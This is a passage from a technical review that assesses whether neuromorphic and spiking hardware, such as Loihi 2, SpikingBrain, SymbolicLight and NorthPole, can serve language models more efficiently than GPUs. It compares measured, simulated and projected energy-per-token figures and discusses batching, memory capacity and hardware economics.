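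Linear attention is a kind of recurrent network that carries a fixed-size state from step to step. Recurrent networks suit neuromorphic chips because each unit can keep its own state in local memory, as the leaky neuron in the first section does. Low-precision weights also help because they take less space and simplify the arithmetic.

### A language model on 24 Loihi 2 chips

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a model that has both features. Apart from a shared scale factor, every weight in its large matrices is −1, 0 or +1. Multiplying an input by a weight then means subtracting it, skipping it or adding it, so the model needs no matrix multiplication in the usual sense. About 35% of the weights are zero. In place of attention, each unit updates a state h:

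h(t) = f(t) · h(t−1) + (1 − f(t)) · c(t)

Here c is new content, and f, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state h to keep. If h was 0.8, f is 0.75 and c is 0.4, the new state is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The unit resembles a leaky neuron whose leak depends on the input, but the chips send 16-bit numbers between units instead of all-or-nothing spikes. The result is therefore neuromorphic but not strictly spiking.

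The model consists of 24 blocks. Abreu and colleagues first ran one block on one chip and estimated from it that the whole model would use 59 millijoules per token and generate 71.3 tokens a second. They assumed that only one chip at a time would draw more than idle power, and they ignored communication between chips. They then ran all 24 blocks, each on its own chip, and measured 405 millijoules per token, about seven times the estimate, at 41.5 tokens a second. The measured figures are the ones to use, although Abreu and colleagues expect further optimization to bring the system close to the estimate.

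They compared it with two ordinary transformers on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, and with the same recurrent model on an H100. All the tests had a batch size of one. The ranges cover texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens:

| Model and hardware | Generation, mJ per token | Generation, tokens per second | Prefill of 500 tokens, mJ per token | Prefill of 16,000 tokens, mJ per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, 370M, 24 Loihi 2 chips | 405 | 41.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
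| Recurrent, 370M, H100 | 9,800–10,100 | 13.2–13.5 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-style transformer, 400M, Jetson | 719–1,200 | 12.8–15.2 | 11.7 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2 transformer, 500M, Jetson | 785–1,200 | 12.6–15.4 | 17.9 | 5.3 |

When generating text, Loihi 2 used 44% less energy than the Llama-style model's best result and 48% less than Qwen2's, and it was almost three times as fast. It began answering a 500-token prompt after 99 milliseconds, compared with 659 for the Llama-style model. The H100 performed very poorly at generation because a single user running a tiny model leaves most of the chip idle. For prompts of 4,000 tokens or more, the H100 used less energy than Loihi 2, and at 16,000 tokens it used a quarter as much.

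On Loihi 2, generation used 109 times as much energy per token as prefill. In prefill, the first chip can start on the next token while the second works on the previous one, so all 24 chips stay busy. In generation, the first chip can't start on a token until the previous one has passed through every block, so 23 chips are idle at any moment. Because the weights stay in place, tokens don't have to be processed together to share each fetch, but the chips still need many tokens in progress at once to be efficient. Interleaving many users' conversations could provide enough tokens if the chips had room for a separate state for each user, but Abreu and colleagues tested only one user.

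### How good was the baseline?

The Jetson ran its transformers with 16-bit weights. At that precision, 400 million weights take up 0.8 gigabytes, so generating 15 tokens a second requires reading about 12 gigabytes a second. Nvidia rates the board's memory at 68 gigabytes a second or more. The transformers therefore ran at less than a fifth of the speed the memory allowed, and better software or fewer bits per weight would probably have saved energy too.

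In an unrelated experiment, Liu (2026), in *SymbolicLight V2*, ran a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on the ROCK 5T, a small, inexpensive ARM computer with a built-in conventional accelerator. With 8-bit weights and activations, it used 259 millijoules per output token and produced 37.7 tokens a second. Both figures include reading a 32-token prompt, and the energy figure covers the whole board and losses in its power adapter. The board nearly matched the speed of 24 Loihi 2 chips and used about a third less energy. The two experiments differed in their workloads and measuring equipment, and the Loihi 2 system would compare better on long texts because its energy per token doesn't rise. Even so, its lead over the Jetson is weak evidence that it beats conventional hardware in general.

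The Loihi 2 model was also much less capable than the Qwen model it beat. Its quantized version averaged 39.8% on six multiple-choice tests in a GPU simulation, compared with 51.1% for Qwen2. Guessing would give about 33%, so Qwen2 was nearly three times as far above chance. Most of that gap comes from training rather than the recurrent design, since a comparable transformer reached only 41.1%.

The energy measurement also leaves out the layers that turn tokens into numbers and numbers back into tokens, because they were not on the chips. In preliminary tests, the output layer took seven more chips, which would bring the total to 31.

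Later reports give larger gains. Xu and colleagues cite a multi-chip Loihi 2 result of up to 10 times less energy and 4 times higher throughput than edge GPUs. But the 24-chip measurements support at most a fivefold energy saving in prefill and a threefold saving in generation, the latter compared with transformers handling the longest texts. The tenfold figure is closer to what the one-chip estimate would give.

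*Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes a more promising approach, a sparse model of the same size that needs only 20% of its MACs on average. Applying this sparsity to the 24-chip measurements gives an estimated 5.4-fold cut in both time and energy for generation, to about 75 millijoules per token. The estimate for prefill is 3.5-fold because the busiest block still needs 31% of its MACs and limits the speed of the whole pipeline. At about 75 millijoules, Loihi 2 would use much less energy per token than the 8-bit Qwen model on the ROCK 5T, but nobody has yet measured a result that low.

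### SpikingBrain and the fortyfold saving

SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a family of much larger models, and its results come from GPUs, an ordinary CPU and circuit simulations. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-7B, an existing transformer with 7 billion parameters, and replaced its attention with a mixture of linear attention and attention limited to the latest 4,000 tokens. They then trained the model on about 150 billion more tokens, using hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. A larger version has 76 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for each token. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the smaller model scored 65.8%, compared with 74.2% for the original. The larger one scored 73.6%, compared with 75.3% for the original under slightly different test conditions.

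The best-known result is that the 7-billion-parameter model starts answering a prompt of 4 million tokens over 100 times sooner than the original. Both models ran on H100 GPUs, and the speedup comes from replacing standard attention, not from neuromorphic hardware. The figure is also partly an extrapolation, since the longest direct comparison, at 1 million tokens, showed a speedup of 26.5 times.

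A separate step produces the spikes. Each unit divides its activation by a threshold that depends on the average size of the activations, rounds the result to a whole number, and encodes that number in binary as a series of positive or negative spikes. The number 5, for example, is 101 in binary, so it takes two spikes over three time steps. Most of the numbers are small, and they average 1.13 spikes each. Pan and colleagues multiply this average by 0.03 pJ, the energy of an 8-bit addition, to get 0.034 pJ per connection. They compare this with 1.5 pJ for a 16-bit MAC and 0.23 pJ for an 8-bit one, and conclude that spikes reduce energy use by factors of 43 and 6.8, respectively.

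A factor of 6.5 in the larger figure comes from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which conventional accelerators can also do. Both figures count only arithmetic and use energies for 45-nanometre chips, and Pan and colleagues call their hardware assumptions idealized. When a model generates text for a single user, arithmetic uses little of the energy if the weights are in external memory, because fetching an 8-bit weight takes at least 100 times as much energy as using it. An event-driven chip can skip fetching the weights for a unit that sends no spikes, but only 18.4% of units send none. The total saving against an 8-bit model would therefore be a factor of about 1.2.

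The second version gives better evidence about the arithmetic. Pan and colleagues designed a circuit for SpikingBrain 2.0 and simulated its logic gates with data from the real network, using a 28-nanometre process. They compared it with a circuit for ordinary 8-bit matrix multiplication:

| | 8-bit circuit | Spiking circuit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at 250 MHz | 310 mW | 161 mW | 48% |
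| Power at 500 MHz | 593 mW | 317 mW | 47% |
| Area | 2.17 mm² | 0.64 mm² | 71% |

Halving the power is a far smaller gain than a factor of 43, or even 6.8, and it may not save energy, because energy also depends on how long each circuit takes to do the same job. The spiking circuit receives its spikes one after another, in seven steps for each 8-bit value. It would save energy only if it took less than about 1.9 times as long as the 8-bit circuit. If both handled the same number of connections per clock cycle, the spiking circuit would take seven times as long and use 3.7 times as much energy. Pan and colleagues report no time or energy per token for either circuit. The reduction in area is more useful, since three spiking circuits would fit in the space of one 8-bit circuit. Running three at once would shorten the job but triple the power.

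SpikingBrain 2.0 also shows what a model can lose when most of its layers no longer use full attention. The 5-billion-parameter model was built from Qwen3-4B. Of its 36 layers, 26 use a form of linear attention, nine use attention that looks up only selected parts of the text, and one keeps full attention. It scores close to the original on many standard tests, but it scored 50.9% on a test of finding information in 32,000 tokens of text, compared with 62.3% for a Qwen3-4B model. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, its reasoning version scored 33.3% and Qwen's scored 76.7%. Further training raised SpikingBrain's score to 46.7%. Pan and colleagues attribute this gap to a lack of difficult training examples. They may be right, but they have not closed the gap.

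Even the speed advantage appears only with very long texts. After a prompt of 128,000 tokens, SpikingBrain 2.0 took 9.0 milliseconds to generate each token on eight A100 GPUs, while the original model took 6.3. SpikingBrain 2.0 was slightly faster with a prompt of 512,000 tokens.

### SymbolicLight on a GPU and on a programmable chip

Ting Liu of SymbolicLight Research in Foshan, China, trained a spiking language model from scratch instead of converting an existing one. *SymbolicLight V1* (Liu, 2026) reports that the model has 194 million parameters and combines spikes with ordinary continuous signals. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 7.7% higher than that of a GPT-2 model of about the same size trained on the same data.

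In samples taken during training, about 90% of the outputs of the layer that turns tokens into spikes were zero. On an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, however, the model produced only 22.8 tokens a second and used roughly 2,848 millijoules per token, compared with 91.5 tokens a second and 905 millijoules per token for GPT-2. The energy figures are rough because Liu read the power after generation had finished. The main reason for the poor result is that the GPU software multiplied the zeros along with everything else, so they saved no work.

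SymbolicLight V2 runs on hardware that can skip them. Liu built it on an FPGA card, the Alveo U50C, which keeps the weights in high-bandwidth memory. The model sends graded signed spikes, and the circuit calculates

y = Σ eⱼ · Wⱼ, over only those inputs j for which eⱼ is not zero

where eⱼ is the number sent by input j and Wⱼ is the row of weights for that input. If an input is silent, the FPGA doesn't fetch its row. The circuit still has to multiply, as with any graded spikes.

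Liu ran three successive versions of the circuit with identical weights, which gives an unusually direct measure of what skipping zeros is worth:

| Version of the circuit | Tokens per second | Energy per generated token |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches every row | 474.6 | 60.9 mJ |
| Fetches only rows with active inputs | 544.2 | 49.0 mJ |
| Also loads only the filled part of the KV cache | 643.2 | 44.1 mJ |

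Skipping silent rows reduced the weight data by 52% in a simulation but cut energy use on the card by only 19%. The second improvement, which is unrelated to spikes, saved a further 10%. One reason for the modest gains is that the card draws 23.6 watts when idle with the model loaded. Idle power accounted for 83% of the energy per token, so the circuit saved energy mainly by finishing sooner. A purpose-built chip with low idle power might do much better, though Liu does not estimate by how much.

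Liu also compared the card with a much larger GPU, Nvidia's RTX 5090, running the same model in 32-bit arithmetic. Each request produced 128 tokens, and the energy includes reading the prompt:

| Prompt length | FPGA, mJ per output token | GPU, mJ per output token | GPU ÷ FPGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 55 | 405 | 7.4 |
| 128 tokens | 93 | 419 | 4.5 |
| 256 tokens | 150 | 425 | 2.8 |

The advantage shrinks quickly as prompts get longer because the FPGA processes the prompt one token at a time. It takes 425 milliseconds to process 256 tokens, while the GPU processes them together and produces its first output token in about 3 milliseconds. If the trend in the table continued, the GPU would use less energy for prompts longer than about 800 tokens, which is short for a request that includes a document or a conversation.

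Full precision also puts the GPU at a slight disadvantage. In a separate test, storing the weights in 8 bits reduced its energy use by 12%. A larger problem is that a model with 194 million parameters, run for one user, is far too small to use an RTX 5090's full capacity.

V2 had a perplexity of 14.75, worse than the 12.50 of an ordinary GPT-2 model trained on the same data. On a set of four-way questions about arithmetic, sequences and simple code, it scored 23.4%, slightly below chance, while a version without the new spikes scored 43.5%. V2 failed the quality standards that Liu had set in advance for moving on to larger models.

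The ROCK 5T computer provides a fairer test of usefulness because several models ran on it. With a 32-token prompt on the computer's ordinary processor, V2 used 151 millijoules per token, while SmolLM2, a conventional model with 135 million parameters, used 112 millijoules and was 1.7 times as fast. With a 256-token prompt, V2 used more than twice as much energy as SmolLM2.

### When tokens share weights

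Other projects estimate how much energy spiking language models would save on hardware that does not yet exist. Xu and colleagues estimate that their spike-driven models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, use up to 13 times less energy than 4-bit versions of the same kind of model, and 7 times less than an earlier spiking one. A 4-bit model is a much fairer baseline than a 16-bit one. But when several of the same researchers simulated a circuit for SpikingBrain 2.0, power use fell only by half.

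Wu, Ruah and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models*, combined spikes with the diffusion models described in the section on analog memory. A diffusion model can work on a block of several tokens at once, so it can use each fetched weight for all of them. Wu and colleagues calculate the weight data needed per token, as a fraction of what an ordinary model needs, as

(1 − σ^(B·T)) / B

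where σ is the fraction of spikes that are zero, B is the number of tokens in the block, and T is the number of time steps. The part in brackets is the chance that a row of weights has at least one active input, so that the chip has to load it.

By this formula, sparsity saves little memory traffic when several tokens share each loaded row. With 90% zeros and eight time steps, a chip that processes one token at a time loads 57% of the rows, so sparsity saves 43% of the traffic. With four tokens in a block, almost every row is needed by at least one token, and the chip loads 97%. Traffic per token falls to 24% of the original, compared with 25% from sharing alone. Batching users has the same effect. The formula assumes that zeros occur independently, but in a real network some units may stay silent for every token, which would preserve more of the saving. Sparsity still reduces the arithmetic,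 whatever the block size.

Wu and colleagues expect combining spiking networks with diffusion models to work best on chips with plenty of on-board memory, where arithmetic rather than memory limits the speed. Their model has about 250 million parameters and translates German into English. They simulated the spikes on a GPU and calculated speed and energy use from a formula and assumed hardware figures, such as 0.5 pJ to move a bit within a chip. In these calculations, the spiking diffusion model was faster and used less energy than the ordinary versions, but its translations were slightly worse. Increasing the block size beyond four tokens did not make it any faster.

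### Eight thousand chips

The models that have run on neuromorphic hardware are thousands of times smaller than the largest conventional ones. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Patel and Singh give Loihi 2 a capacity of 120 million synapses per chip. With one weight per synapse, a trillion-parameter model would need

10¹² / (1.2 × 10⁸) ≈ 8,300 chips

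That would fill more than seven Hala Points, which have 1,152 chips each. Three of Intel's Crescent Island cards could hold the same number of 8-bit weights in their external memory.

In practice, a trillion-parameter model would probably need many more than 8,300 chips. The 370-million-parameter model needs 31 chips including its output layer, or about 12 million parameters per chip, a tenth of the nominal capacity. At that density, a trillion parameters would take 84,000 chips, or 73 Hala Points. The chips in the 24-chip test drew about 0.7 watts each, although nearly all of them were idle at any moment. At the same power per chip, 8,300 chips would draw about 6 kilowatts and 84,000 would draw about 59 kilowatts.

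Some large models divide much of their network into "experts" and run only a few of them for each token, which should suit event-driven chips. Kimi K2, for example, uses only about 3% of its parameters per token. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that on GPUs this design raises the fixed energy of a request when there are few users, because the work breaks up into small pieces. On a neuromorphic machine, the chips that hold unused experts could receive no messages, but they would still draw static power and add to the machine's purchase price.

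Communication between chips adds further uncertainty. In the 24-chip test, each block fitted on one chip, so only one set of activations had to cross to the next chip at each step, and the slowdown levelled off after about five chips. A trillion-parameter model with 60 layers would spread each layer over about 140 chips even at the nominal capacity, and those chips would have to exchange data within the layer. The energy of a message between chips isn't public. Oh and Lee had to assume a value for the first Loihi chip in their simulator, and they allow for anything from 3.6 to 360 pJ. They estimate Loihi 2's energies per event by scaling down those of the first chip, so the energy of chip-to-chip traffic in a machine of this size is at least as uncertain.

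When it announced Hala Point, Intel suggested that future neuromorphic language models could save gigawatt-hours by learning continuously instead of being retrained periodically. That saving depends on a learning method that nobody has yet shown to work at the scale of a language model.

In the following table, "measured" means that researchers ran the model on physical hardware and recorded the hardware's power use. "Simulated" means that they reproduced the circuit in detail in software, and "projected" means that they calculated the result from operation counts, assumed energies or a smaller test.

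| Result | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 370M model on 24 Loihi 2 chips: 405 mJ per generated token | Abreu and colleagues | measured, without input and output layers |
| Same model, scaled up from one chip: 59 mJ | Abreu and colleagues | projected |
| Sparse 370M model: 5.4 times less energy than the 24-chip result | *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* | projected |
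| SpikingBrain 1.0: 43 times less energy than 16-bit arithmetic | Pan and colleagues | projected, arithmetic only |
| SpikingBrain 2.0: about half the power of an 8-bit circuit | Pan and colleagues | simulated, with no energy per token |
| SymbolicLight V1 on a GPU: about three times the energy of GPT-2 | Liu | measured, roughly |
| SymbolicLight V2 on an FPGA: 7.4 times less energy than a 32-bit GPU with a short prompt | Liu | measured, from the cards' own sensors |
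| Spike-driven models: up to 13 times less energy than 4-bit versions | Xu and colleagues | projected |
| Spiking diffusion model: less energy per token than ordinary versions | Wu and colleagues | projected from simulated spikes |
| Trillion-parameter model: 8,300 to 84,000 Loihi 2 chips | calculated above | projected |

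## Why does frontier AI still run on conventional accelerators?

Frontier models, the most capable ones of their day, run on GPUs and similar chips partly because they need far more memory than a neuromorphic chip has. These conventional chips can also process many users' requests in a batch, which removes much of the data movement that neuromorphic chips are designed to avoid.

### One user and a hundred

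Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, write the amount of data that a GPU has to read for each generated token as

M / B + K · L

where M is the size of the weights, B the number of users in the batch, K the size of one token's entry in the KV cache, and L the number of tokens in the text so far. Users share the weights but not the KV cache, so only the first term shrinks as the batch grows. On Nvidia's GH200, the memory traffic of three models differed from this formula by less than 0.2% on average.

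For example, Llama-3 70B has 70 billion weights. Suppose it uses 8-bit numbers throughout and each user's text is 4,096 tokens long. With the earlier figures of 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3e and 246 femtojoules for a MAC, each token takes the following energy:

| Step | Batch of 1 | Batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the weights | 1,926 mJ | 19 mJ |
| Fetching the user's keys and values | 18 mJ | 18 mJ |
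| Multiplying by the weights | 17 mJ | 17 mJ |
| Total | about 1,960 mJ | about 55 mJ |

If a chip kept the weights beside its arithmetic circuits and could read them without using any energy, it would use 1/55 as much energy as the GPU with one user, but only 35% less with 100 users. Keeping the keys and values on the chip as well would raise the saving for 100 users to 69%, but they would take up 67 gigabytes, nearly as much as the weights.

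A higher figure for memory-access energy changes this only a little. *LLMET* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 5.74 pJ per bit for HBM3e, which would raise the 35% to 40%. It also shows that reading the 40-megabyte on-chip cache of Nvidia's A100 takes about 0.5 pJ per bit. Once seven users share a fetch from HBM3e at 3.44 pJ per bit, each user's share of the energy is less than the energy of reading that cache. The small memories in a neuromorphic core take less energy to read than a large cache, but they still take some.

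Measured savings from batching are usually smaller than the calculation suggests, because a GPU spends energy on things other than memory and arithmetic. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) cites a finding that batch size can change energy per token several-fold, far less than the 36-fold difference in the table. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference* (Chkir, Danish and colleagues, 2026) reports that batching up to eight requests on an A100 cut energy per token by as much as 87%, close to the 87.5% that perfect sharing among eight users would save.

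Batching has two limits that leave room for other designs. First, with a text of 128,000 tokens, fetching the keys and values in the example would take about 577 millijoules per token, whatever the batch size. Second, *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that larger batches can cut energy per token three- to fivefold but make each user wait longer between tokens.

Memory capacity matters as much as the energy of each access. *TokenJoule* (2026) models an A100 with different kinds of memory, serving a model with 235 billion weights. When users needed more than 20 tokens a second, batches were small and HBM was the most efficient. At lower speeds, GDDR7, which sits further from the processor, produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule as HBM because its greater capacity allowed larger batches, even though each bit took 1.4 times as much energy to fetch. Neuromorphic designs have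 the opposite trade-off, with less memory that takes less energy to access.

### Brain-like features in ordinary chips

Makers of conventional accelerators have adopted several features that help make brains efficient, whether or not they had brains in mind.

Low-precision arithmetic is the most successful technique. Yang and Armour found that developers' own 8-bit versions of their models used about a quarter less energy than the 16-bit versions, with no measurable loss in overall score. Current GPUs also support 4-bit arithmetic.

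Sparsity has been harder to adopt. Patel and Singh describe a pattern in which two of every four weights are zero, which lets a GPU skip them predictably. GPUs exploit zeros poorly when they fall in arbitrary places or change with every input, because memory access becomes irregular. Neuromorphic chips handle such zeros well, so they still have an advantage here. The gap is narrower for idle circuits. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) notes that specialised chips such as Google's TPUs can power down inactive units from one clock cycle to the next.

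Mixture-of-experts models get a coarser kind of sparsity from software. Kimi K2, for instance, uses about 3% of its weights for each token, so a chip serving a single user fetches only that 3%. But different users need different experts. If each token used a random 3% of the weights, a batch of 100 tokens, one per user, would need 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95%, of the weights, and each fetched weight would serve only about three users. A service with thousands of users can spread the experts over many GPUs so that each fetched weight again serves many users. With fewer users, a chip that stored all the experts where it does the computation would have an advantage, provided it had room for them.

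Designers of conventional accelerators are also adding on-chip memory. Lee and colleagues simulated an Nvidia A100 with its cache enlarged from 40 megabytes to 1 gigabyte by stacking memory cells above the processor's circuits. The simulated chip used 44% less energy when Llama-3.1 70B processed a 16,000-token prompt. On a simulated chip resembling the newer B200, a 4-gigabyte cache reduced energy use by at most 24%. The savings shrank with larger batches because arithmetic then accounted for a larger share of the energy.

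### What NorthPole shows about spikes

IBM's NorthPole goes much further in this direction, without spikes. Dharmendra Modha's group had earlier built the spiking chip TrueNorth. In *NorthPole*, Modha (2023) lists what the newer chip took from the brain, including many parallel cores, low precision, and memory close to computation. The group left out the brain's slow analog neurons with their fixed connections, because silicon works better with fewer, faster digital units that can switch between sets of weights. The cores also follow a schedule set in advance instead of waiting for events.

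NorthPole has 256 cores and 224 megabytes of memory, and it never fetches weights from outside the chip while running a network. According to *Neural inference at the frontier of energy space and time*, it classified 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with a comparable 12-nanometre process, with 22 times lower latency. The Next Platform identifies the GPU as Nvidia's V100, which came out in 2017. The comparison is a fair test of architecture because the chips are from the same manufacturing generation, but it doesn't show how NorthPole compared with the GPUs a buyer could get in 2023. Part of the gain also comes from NorthPole's lower numerical precision, since the V100's matrix units work with 16-bit numbers. Modha (2024), in *Breakthrough edge AI inference performance using NorthPole in 3U VPX form factor*, reports 40,300 images a second at 65.9 watts, or 611 images per joule.

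Language models give a better idea of how NorthPole might compete in a data centre. Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, ran a model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards, and on single GPUs with different batch sizes:

| Hardware | Users in batch | Time per token for each user | Tokens per joule |
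|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 2.5 ms | 0.58 |
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 4.8 ms | 4.8 |
| Nvidia A100 | 64 | 20.1 ms | 8.0 |
| Nvidia L4 | 1 | 9.3 ms | 1.5 |
| Nvidia L4 | 64 | 46.3 ms | 19.2 |
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 1.0 ms | 42.2 |

The paper's headline result, that NorthPole was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as the H100, compares NorthPole serving 28 users with an H100 serving one. With 16 users on the H100, the factor falls to 8.8. Compared with an L4 serving 64 users, NorthPole was 2.2 times as efficient. Appuswamy and colleagues couldn't measure GPU power at each batch size, so they assumed it stayed the same. An H100 serving one user probably draws less than the 700 watts they assumed, which would lower the 72.7 figure. NorthPole also used 4-bit numbers for most of its activations, while the GPUs used 16-bit ones.

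The result is still strong, because NorthPole was faster and more efficient than all of these GPUs despite being made with an older manufacturing process. A GPU can approach NorthPole's efficiency only by making users wait much longer.

The advantage looks weaker in a complete system with a larger model. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needed 84 cards in six servers to run a model with 8 billion weights. The servers drew 10.0 kilowatts and produced 9,552 tokens a second for 28 users, including the time to read their prompts, or about 1 joule per token. The cards drew under 55 watts each, less than half of the total power.

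DeBole and colleagues give no GPU results, but the earlier test allows a rough comparison. A standard server with eight H100s also draws at most about 10 kilowatts. If the H100's speed with 16 users fell in proportion to the size of the model, eight of them would produce about 10,000 tokens a second, and more with larger batches. Comparing whole servers, NorthPole may therefore have little or no energy advantage over the H100, though it would still deliver each user's tokens four or five times faster.

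Memory capacity is the other problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion weights, would need 440 NorthPole cards in 28 servers, though it fits in the memory of a single 80-gigabyte GPU. NorthPole's memory must also hold users' texts, so doubling the maximum length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens halved the number of users from 28 to 14.

Appuswamy and colleagues attribute NorthPole's performance mainly to the bandwidth of its on-chip memory and only secondarily to low precision. If they are right, most of the gain comes from placing memory beside computation, which doesn't require spikes. The SENECA experiment also suggests that spikes contribute less, since they saved about a quarter of the energy on a chip that already skipped zeros. A direct comparison between NorthPole and TrueNorth is less useful. The Next Platform reports that NorthPole was about 4,000 times faster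 at detecting objects, but TrueNorth ran on less than a tenth of a watt.

### A moving target

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that leading GPUs and TPUs have doubled their energy efficiency every two years. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) gives a similar rate for Nvidia's data-centre chips. A trillion 16-bit operations took 14.14 joules on the P100 in 2016, 1.28 on the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 in 2024. The fitted trend is a 31% annual decline in energy per operation, or about 45% more operations per joule each year. At the lowest precision each chip supports, the annual decline is 42%, or about 72% more operations per joule.

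At 40% a year, GPU efficiency rises 2.7-fold in three years, so a rival that takes three years to reach the market needs that large an advantage over today's GPUs just to match the ones on sale when it arrives. NorthPole's 2.2-fold lead over the L4 would last a little more than two years if IBM left the chip unchanged, although a newer manufacturing process would improve it too. The computing power that a dollar buys also grew by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar*.

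These trends are based on peak arithmetic speed, so they overstate progress for small batches. The energy of a 16-bit operation fell by two-thirds between the A100 and the B200, but Lee and colleagues' figures show that the energy used by the accompanying memory fell by only 13%, from 6.6 to 5.74 pJ per bit. Rival hardware therefore has its best chance to compete in serving a few users quickly, where GPUs improve most slowly.

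### Did spiking networks lose a lottery?

Supporters of neuromorphic hardware can reply that GPUs won for reasons other than merit. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Deep learning is Hooker's main example of an idea that nearly failed for lack of suitable hardware. Researchers had backpropagation and deep convolutional networks by the 1980s, but the CPUs of the time were poor at multiplying large matrices. These networks became practical only after researchers began using GPUs, originally designed for graphics. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

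Hooker argues that specialised chips make the problem worse because they make unusual designs harder to try. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the argument to generative AI and warns that hardware tuned for transformers could hold back text diffusion models. Researchers have also adapted transformers to the hardware. Patel and Singh trace a series of changes to attention that each shrank the KV cache to save memory bandwidth.

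The record of spiking networks partly fits Hooker's account, since GPUs train them slowly and gain little from their sparsity. On a GPU, SymbolicLight V1 uses about three times as much energy as GPT-2, and a researcher who judged spiking networks by that result alone would drop them. Hooker also lists neuromorphic computing among the research directions that struggle for funding because they have no immediate commercial use.

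Spiking networks have had their own hardware for more than a decade, and many research groups have had access to it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers prepare algorithms for hardware before it is widely available, and researchers working on spiking networks did so. They found energy savings on small, sparse tasks, but no task of wide interest on which spiking networks were clearly more accurate than ordinary ones. Deep networks, by contrast, were already reading handwritten cheques for banks in the 1990s, long before GPUs helped them.

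The comparison isn't conclusive, because much of deep learning's advantage appeared only at large scale and nobody has built a neuromorphic machine that can train a large network. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. Still, the lottery argument explains why a good idea might be neglected, but doesn't show that any particular neglected idea is good. Ten years of modest results on suitable chips are some evidence against spiking networks.

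Chips have come to support other brain-like ideas, which also suggests that the hardware lottery is less rigid than it sounds. Hooker wrote in 2020 that existing hardware did not support some forms of quantization and pruning, which removes unimportant weights, and predicted that the next few generations of chips would. Chipmakers have since added low-precision formats, and GPUs can now skip zeros in a fixed pattern. Quantization and pruning had already proved useful on ordinary networks, which gave chipmakers a reason to support them.

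### Tools, factories and money

Patel and Singh estimate that GPUs account for roughly 80% of revenue from AI accelerators, in large part because of their software. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* points out that a customer who switches to a specialised chip may get more operations per watt but also has to use that chip's own compiler. Nvidia's customers can usually run a new model on the day of its release, while a start-up's engineers may need weeks to adapt it to their chip, and the model may be out of date soon afterwards.

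Manufacturing is less of an obstacle for digital neuromorphic chips, since factories that make GPUs can also make them. The main difficulty is the cost. Hooker cites $30 million to $80 million and two to three years to develop a new chip, and notes that hardware pays off only if it is used for more than three years. Hardware based on new materials, which many analog memory devices need, takes 10 to 20 years to develop. Patel and Singh report a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that began in 2025 and should last at least until the end of 2027. The shortage could help neuromorphic chips that keep all their weights on board, which don't need this memory but do need much more silicon.

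The five largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on data centres in 2025, according to Patel and Singh. Investors have put much less into brain-inspired hardware. Unconventional AI, which the chip entrepreneur Naveen Rao founded to build computers as energy-efficient as biology, raised $475 million in December 2025. That was exceptionally large for a first funding round, but the five companies spend as much in about ten hours. They spend the $90 million that Sparxity has raised in total in about two hours.

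Other challengers borrow less from the brain and may reach data centres sooner. Axelera AI, which started with low-power chips for cameras and similar devices, uses digital in-memory computing. This puts digital arithmetic inside the memory array and so avoids analog noise. Stevens (2026), in *Power-efficient inference chips let enterprises own AI hardware*, reports that Axelera's new Titania design scales up to a 400-watt chip. The company says a 6-kilowatt server of these chips will perform like leading data-centre GPUs and work in an ordinary air-cooled rack. The goal is plausible, but performance per watt on a named model at a stated batch size would be far more informative than this comparison.

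### What a rival would have to show

A fair inference test would compare rival hardware with a GPU system on a current large model, at the same accuracy and response time, with the GPUs using their best batch size. The test should include long texts and more than one model, because a data centre can't choose hardware for a single network. It should also measure the energy used by the whole system. Yang and Armour cite Google's finding that serving its models takes about 1.7 times as much energy as the active accelerators alone. If the energy used outside the accelerators stayed the same, a chip that used a tenth of the energy would cut the total by a factor of only 2.1.

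*MLPerf Power* (2024) describes a suitable benchmark, which covers machine-learning systems from microwatts to megawatts and requires a minimum accuracy for each task. A threefold lead over current GPUs on this benchmark, at a similar price, would be large enough to last through a normal development cycle. A rival could also succeed without displacing GPUs everywhere. Some customers will pay for very fast responses, which force GPUs into small batches, and NorthPole's results suggest that placing memory beside computation is most valuable to these customers.

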